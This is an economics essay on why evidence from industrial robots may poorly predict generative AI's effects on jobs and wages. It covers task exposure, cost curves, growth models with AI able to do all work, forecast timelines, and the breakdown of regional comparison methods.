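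Statistics on AI budgets, licenses or the share of firms that use AI should therefore predict job losses poorly, and records of which tasks firms have stopped giving to people should predict them better. The distinction between replacing workers and helping them would not matter for AI if spending predicted job losses just as well as those records, and if firms with equal budgets changed their hiring in the same way whether AI replaced their workers or helped them.

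## Mechanisms and methods that break when automation is cognitive

Industrial robots do a narrow range of physical work, and they spread slowly from a few industries. Much of what economists learned from them depends on those two facts. People who could not get factory work had other jobs to go to, and researchers could compare places with many robots to places with few. Generative AI can do parts of far more jobs, and people almost everywhere could use it within months. Some of the mechanisms that softened the effects of robots may therefore be weaker with AI, and some of the methods researchers used to measure those effects may not work.

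### Fewer jobs out of reach

In Germany, new service jobs made up for the factory jobs that robots displaced. Most of the new jobs were in business services such as IT, security and cleaning, which industrial robots could not do. Language models can now do some of the IT work.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates how much work machines still cannot do. The study covers about 19,000 tasks in 900 American occupations, according to a Korean news report (최, 2026, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*). A task counts as exposed if robots can already do it, even if only in a favorable setting such as an assembly line built for them. Physical tasks take up 46 percent of working time, and robots can do about three-quarters of them, or 34 percent of all working time. Adding the tasks exposed to language models brings the total to about 80 percent. The remaining work is highly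 interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack, as much of nursing and general repair does.

By subtraction, about 46 percent of working time is exposed to language models but not to robots. If AI took over only a tenth of that work, it would displace 4.6 percent of working time, almost six times the loss that the German service sector had to make up for. The average German county added 4.6 robots per thousand workers over 20 years, and each robot displaced about 1.7 factory jobs, which comes to 0.8 percent of employment.

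However, the 80 percent figure describes what machines could do. The forecasts of the early 2010s did the same, and they were a poor guide to job losses. Most physical work is still safe in practice because robots cost too much. Young Americans can also still find other work. In payroll data, their employment grew by about 10 percent in the occupations less exposed to AI.

The kind of work that is safe has changed. Young Germans responded to robots by going to university more often and taking service jobs. Someone who can't find work as a programmer may have to look for a job in a warehouse or a care home, or train for years as an electrician. Warehouse and care jobs usually pay less than programming, and their wages could fall if many people make the same move.

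### Robots get cheaper slowly, and software improves fast

Robots are cheaper than people for just 0.3 percent of job tasks, according to Anthropic. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, for example, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the work. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Robot prices have fallen by about 3 percent a year, according to 최. If that continues, robots will be 20 percent cheaper after seven years, which would raise the share of tasks only to 0.8 percent. The share would reach 10 percent after 40 years, when robots would be about 70 percent cheaper.

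The 0.3 percent figure seems low given that the world's factories have 5 million robots. One likely reason is that the study looks at tasks people still do. Robots became cheaper than people long ago for some tasks, such as spot welding on car assembly lines, and those tasks have mostly disappeared from human jobs.

Software has improved much faster than robots. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. Anthropic estimates that each year robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously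 couldn't do.

The success rate affects costs because somebody has to check the results. Suppose a client can hire a freelancer for $500 or first have an agent attempt the project for $20. Checking the agent's work costs $100, and the client hires the freelancer if the agent fails. The table shows the average cost per project.

| Agent's success rate | Average cost per project | Compared with hiring the freelancer |
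|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $608 | 22% more |
| 21% | $515 | 3% more |
| 41.3% | $414 | 17% less |
| 90% | $170 | 66% less |

In this example, the agent is not worth using until it succeeds about a quarter of the time. Just above that point it is so-so automation, which takes work from freelancers but saves clients little. If the success rate keeps rising, the savings become large even if the agent's price stays the same. A robot's savings depend much more on the cost of hardware and installation.

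Fast progress on a test need not mean fast adoption. A freelance project comes with a written brief and a clear end, which many tasks inside a company lack. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) cites research in which language models completed about half of the tasks open to them at least as well as an average worker, although only 11 percent of S&P 500 companies had integrated AI deeply. It also cites an earlier study of computer vision, which found that only a minority of the exposed tasks would have been cheaper to automate at the time.

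Human attention can also become the bottleneck. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Code per employee and sales per salesperson still rose, so limited attention slowed the gains without stopping them. Few other employers have reorganized their work around AI to the same extent.

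### Exposure rises with pay

Robots mostly affect manual workers on low and middle pay, whereas AI can do much of the work in better-paid jobs. Webb (2019) was one of the first economists to show this, by comparing the text of patents with job descriptions. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports that Webb found a strong link between an occupation's AI exposure and its average wage. Webb concluded that AI might reduce wage inequality, except among the highest earners.

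Patents from before 2019 are a poor guide to today's language models, but newer measures show a similar pattern. *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of research by Anthropic, reports that workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are more likely to be older, female, well educated and well paid. Workers exposed to robots are more likely to be male, less educated and poorly paid, according to the company's robot study.

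Sartor and colleagues confirmed the contrast using a more forward-looking measure. They had a language model rate how closely 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects or moving over rough ground, relate to 52 human abilities. They then weighted the abilities by their importance in each of 774 occupations. Pile-driver operators, sewing machine operators and loggers rank near the top, and university teachers near the bottom. Exposure to robotics, unlike exposure to generative AI, is higher in jobs with lower wages and educational requirements. One exception is airline pilots, who rank 14th. Telemarketers are poorly paid but rank third from last for robotics. Their work is mostly talking, so they are an obvious target for AI that can speak.

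In the task model, replacing well-paid workers should save more. If software does an hour's work for $10, it saves 50 percent when it replaces someone who earns $20 an hour and 87.5 percent when it replaces someone who earns $80. The productivity effect would then be larger per hour of work displaced, and more of the loss would fall on people with savings.

Exposure scores don't show who loses within an occupation. The workers most exposed to AI tend to be older, but young people are the ones American employers have stopped hiring for exposed work. Schaal's possible explanation is that better-paid occupations rely more on tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down), and experienced staff have more of it.

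The measures are also unreliable. Webb's patent-based scores correlate at only 0.31 with Felten and co-authors' scores based on AI benchmarks, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Schaal's index agrees well with a later measure designed for language models, but does not correlate positively with older measures of automation. A study that uses one index may therefore find that AI harms workers who would count as unexposed under another.

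### Services sold close to home

A German carmaker that cuts its prices can win customers around the world, but law firms, accountants and schools mostly serve people nearby. If every law firm in a city adopts the same AI tools, their combined sales depend on how much more legal work clients buy when prices fall, which is probably not much.

Services spend more of their revenue on labor than factories do, so in the task model they can avoid cutting jobs even if demand is less responsive to price. Suppose a law firm has a labor share of 80 percent, and AI takes over a tenth of its workers' tasks at a saving of 60 percent. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, the productivity gain is 4.8 percent, compared with 3.6 percent at a factory with a labor share of 60 percent. To keep all its jobs, the law firm needs a demand elasticity of about 2.6, and the factory needs 3.3. If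 demand for legal services has an elasticity of only 0.8, employment at the law firm falls by 8.6 percent.

Local demand could be more elastic than this. Many people with a legal problem never see a lawyer because of the cost, and more of them might if the price fell enough. Sales can also grow without exports, since cheaper robots raised Japanese manufacturers' domestic sales but not their exports. Many cognitive services, such as translation and programming, are also easy to sell across borders, as the projects in the Remote Labor Index show. Lower prices could raise a country's sales of these services, as they did for German cars, but part of the gain would come at the expense of workers abroad.

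### New tasks and the end of human bottlenecks

In the past, new tasks gave people work that machines could not do. A dial telephone exchange could connect calls but not type letters, so young women who would have become operators found work as secretaries. A general-purpose AI model may be able to do a new task as soon as someone describes it. If so, new tasks would raise output without creating much work for people.

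At Anthropic, AI has created new work so far. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees spend more time on what they call "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgment and independence, and less on technical expertise. Junior positions make up a smaller share of technical hiring, so the new work seems to favor experienced people. The new work may also be temporary, because one agent can check another. This evidence comes from a single fast-growing company that sells AI, and it doesn't show whether people will keep the new tasks.

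#### An economy where machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers the extreme case in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all valuable work, including physical work, given enough computing power. He assumes that computing power grows without limit, and he separates work that is essential for growth, which he calls bottleneck work, from supplementary work. Producing energy and food, delivering goods and doing science are probably bottlenecks. The economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, which might include hospitality, design, customer support and academic economics.

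In this model, machines eventually do every bottleneck task, though people may work alongside them on some. People cannot keep an essential task to themselves indefinitely, even one they are relatively best at. If only people did that task, the machines' output on the others would keep growing while human output did not, so the human task would become scarcer and more expensive until it was worth using computers for it too.

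After that, a worker is worth the computing power it would take to replace them. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck:

*output = value of a unit of computing power × (computing power of machines + computing power needed to replace all workers)*

Suppose replacing all workers would take 100 units of computing power, and machines supply another 100. Workers then receive half of all income. If machines later supply 900 units, output is five times as large, but workers receive only 10 percent of it, because their pay has not changed. As computing power grows, workers' share of income approaches zero. Restrepo finds that the average wage would still be higher than before AGI, but it would no longer rise with the economy.

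People may also keep some supplementary work. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated" because growth does not depend on it. Wages for such work would not keep rising, however, because machines would take over once wages exceeded the cost of the computing power. The work stays with people only because there are enough of them to do it for less.

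The theory does not predict when any of this would happen. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and the human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all existing computers together could match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. This comparison is very rough, because software might need much less computing power than a brain does for the same work. But it shows that the labor share could stay high for some time after AI became able to do every job.

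#### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* why the change could be slow. In their model, every task is essential, and the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit total output.

An invented economy illustrates this. It has many equally important tasks, each with the same number of workers at first, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Machines then begin to supply some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. The table shows total output relative to a starting value of 1.

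| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |

If displaced workers find nothing else to do, unlimited machine output in half of all tasks only doubles total output. Most of the gains come when machines take over the last tasks. In this example, people receive all the income as long as some tasks still require them, because machine output is free. Automating the other tasks then makes human work more valuable, the opposite of Restrepo's result.

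Jones and Tonetti based their model on American growth since 1950. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, total factor productivity in private business would have grown 87 percent less by 2023. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms automated each year, a step they describe as "heroic".

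They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060 and incomes in the model become infinite. These figures are preliminary and have already changed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a critical essay about an earlier version, gives a 4 percent increase in output by 2040 and a growth explosion some time after 2100.

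Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed set of tasks, so it can't be used to test whether new tasks would protect workers. They treat inventions as better ways of doing old tasks, so a satellite-guided tractor is a new way of tilling the soil. In their model, change is slow only because some existing tasks are hard to automate.

The two theories differ mainly on whether machines will eventually do the last essential tasks. In Restrepo's model, the high price of human work on a bottleneck task is itself a reason to automate it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies that model so that some essential physical tasks are extremely expensive or impossible to automate, and labor's share of income then settles above zero. The high cost of robots supports the modified model for the next few decades. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because AI could help engineers design cheaper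 and more capable robots.

### The spread of forecasts

At the end of 2026, forecasts of when AI could do nearly all cognitive work ranged from 2027 to 2040 or later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. According to Nextgov/FCW's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

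Others expect full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040, and about a 20 percent chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029.

Forecasts of economic growth differ even more. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Acemoglu that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that put the figure at 0.7 points. Both estimates predate most of AI's recent progress. At the other extreme, the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts economic growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The post attributes the gap mainly to earlier automation.

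Surveys suggest that people disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic's staff about AI's future. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's staff know more about the technology than most people, but they also chose to work for a company whose success depends on it.

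These dates are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, not of job losses. An AI system might be able to do a job years before firms adopt it, and in Restrepo's theory people might keep some jobs permanently. But the robot studies cover decades in which machines slowly took over a small share of tasks. If the early forecasts are right, most of the adjustment to AI would take less time than a single study covers.

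### Why regional comparisons stop working

To copy the shift-share design of the robot studies, economists would need a unit of AI to count. They could count users, subscriptions or tokens, but one subscriber may ask a question once a month while another runs agents all night. The same number of tokens also does more work as models improve.

Location is another problem. A robot that welds in Detroit can't also weld in Pittsburgh. Schaal points out that AI is intangible and that many people can use it at once, so results for robots may not apply to it. A model in a Virginia data center can draft contracts in every American city at the same time. If a company in Denver uses it instead of a translator in Ohio, the adoption and the job loss occur in different local labor markets.

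AI also leaves no clean comparison group. Suppose robots eliminate 4 percent of car-making jobs, which make up 11 percent of employment in one town and 1 percent in another. Now suppose AI eliminates 4 percent of office jobs, which make up 50 percent of employment in one town and 40 percent in another. No other jobs change.

| | More exposed town | Less exposed town | Gap between towns | Average loss |
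|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | −0.44% | −0.04% | 0.40 points | 0.24% |
| AI | −2.0% | −1.6% | 0.40 points | 1.8% |

A regional study would find the same gap between the two towns in both cases, even though AI destroyed more than seven times as many jobs on average. The less exposed town shows roughly what would have happened without robots, but both towns lose many jobs to AI, so comparing them misses most of the loss (the "missing intercept" problem).

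Researchers can't learn much from differences in timing either. American cities switched to dial telephones in different years, and several European countries adopted robots before the United States did. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in most countries at once, and no country adopted it early enough for its experience to serve as a forecast for the others.

Regions differ in their exposure to AI, and comparing San Francisco with a farming county might still reveal a very large effect. But San Francisco also has many AI companies, depends on investors who react to interest rates, and has many people who work from home. Any of these could explain a difference in employment. Robot studies had a similar problem with car-making towns, but economists could check whether robots in other industries had the same effect.

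Some other methods still work. Raymond and Dillon, for example, used the dates of contract reviews to estimate how GitHub Copilot affected hiring. Employers could create better evidence by introducing AI in randomly chosen offices first. Such studies can measure how AI affects the people in an office or firm, but they also have a missing intercept, so they can't measure its effect on the economy as a whole.

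### Extending an estimate from 10 to 30 percent

Even a good estimate of the effects of past automation may be useless for predicting the effects of much larger changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo, for example, compared 500 groups of American workers and found that when a group lost 10 percent more of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 15 percent relative to other groups.

Suppose AI takes over 30 percent of office workers' tasks. If each 10 percent of tasks lost lowers their relative wages by 15 percent, multiplying by three gives a 45 percent fall. Compounding the 15 percent loss three times gives 39 percent, so the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of method. A bigger problem is that the estimate describes a difference between groups. The table applies the simple multiplication to four cases.

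| Tasks that office workers lose | Tasks that everyone else loses | Predicted fall in office workers' relative wages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 15% |
| 30% | 0% | 45% |
| 30% | 20% | 15% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% |

In the last row, office workers lose as many tasks as in the second row, but the predicted effect is zero because every other group loses as many too. The estimate leaves out changes that all groups share, so wages could still change.

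The task model can give a figure only with further assumptions. If machines take over 30 percent of every group's tasks and reduce the cost of those tasks by 30 percent, the model implies that everyone's real wages rise by about 9 percent. If the cost saving is only 5 percent, wages rise by 1.5 percent. Someone who applied the 45 percent figure to all workers would predict a collapse in wages where the model predicts a small gain.

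The forecast gain is also unreliable. The formulas in Restrepo's review are approximations for small changes, and automating 30 percent of all work would be a large change. If chips and electricity became scarce, their owners would also receive part of the gain. When robots displaced welders, those workers could compete for jobs in warehouses and shops, where machines had taken over few tasks. The 15 percent estimate reflects a period in which such jobs were available. If every group lost 30 percent of its tasks at once, displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move into, and the data from 1980 to 2016 don't show how far wages would have to fall before they found work.
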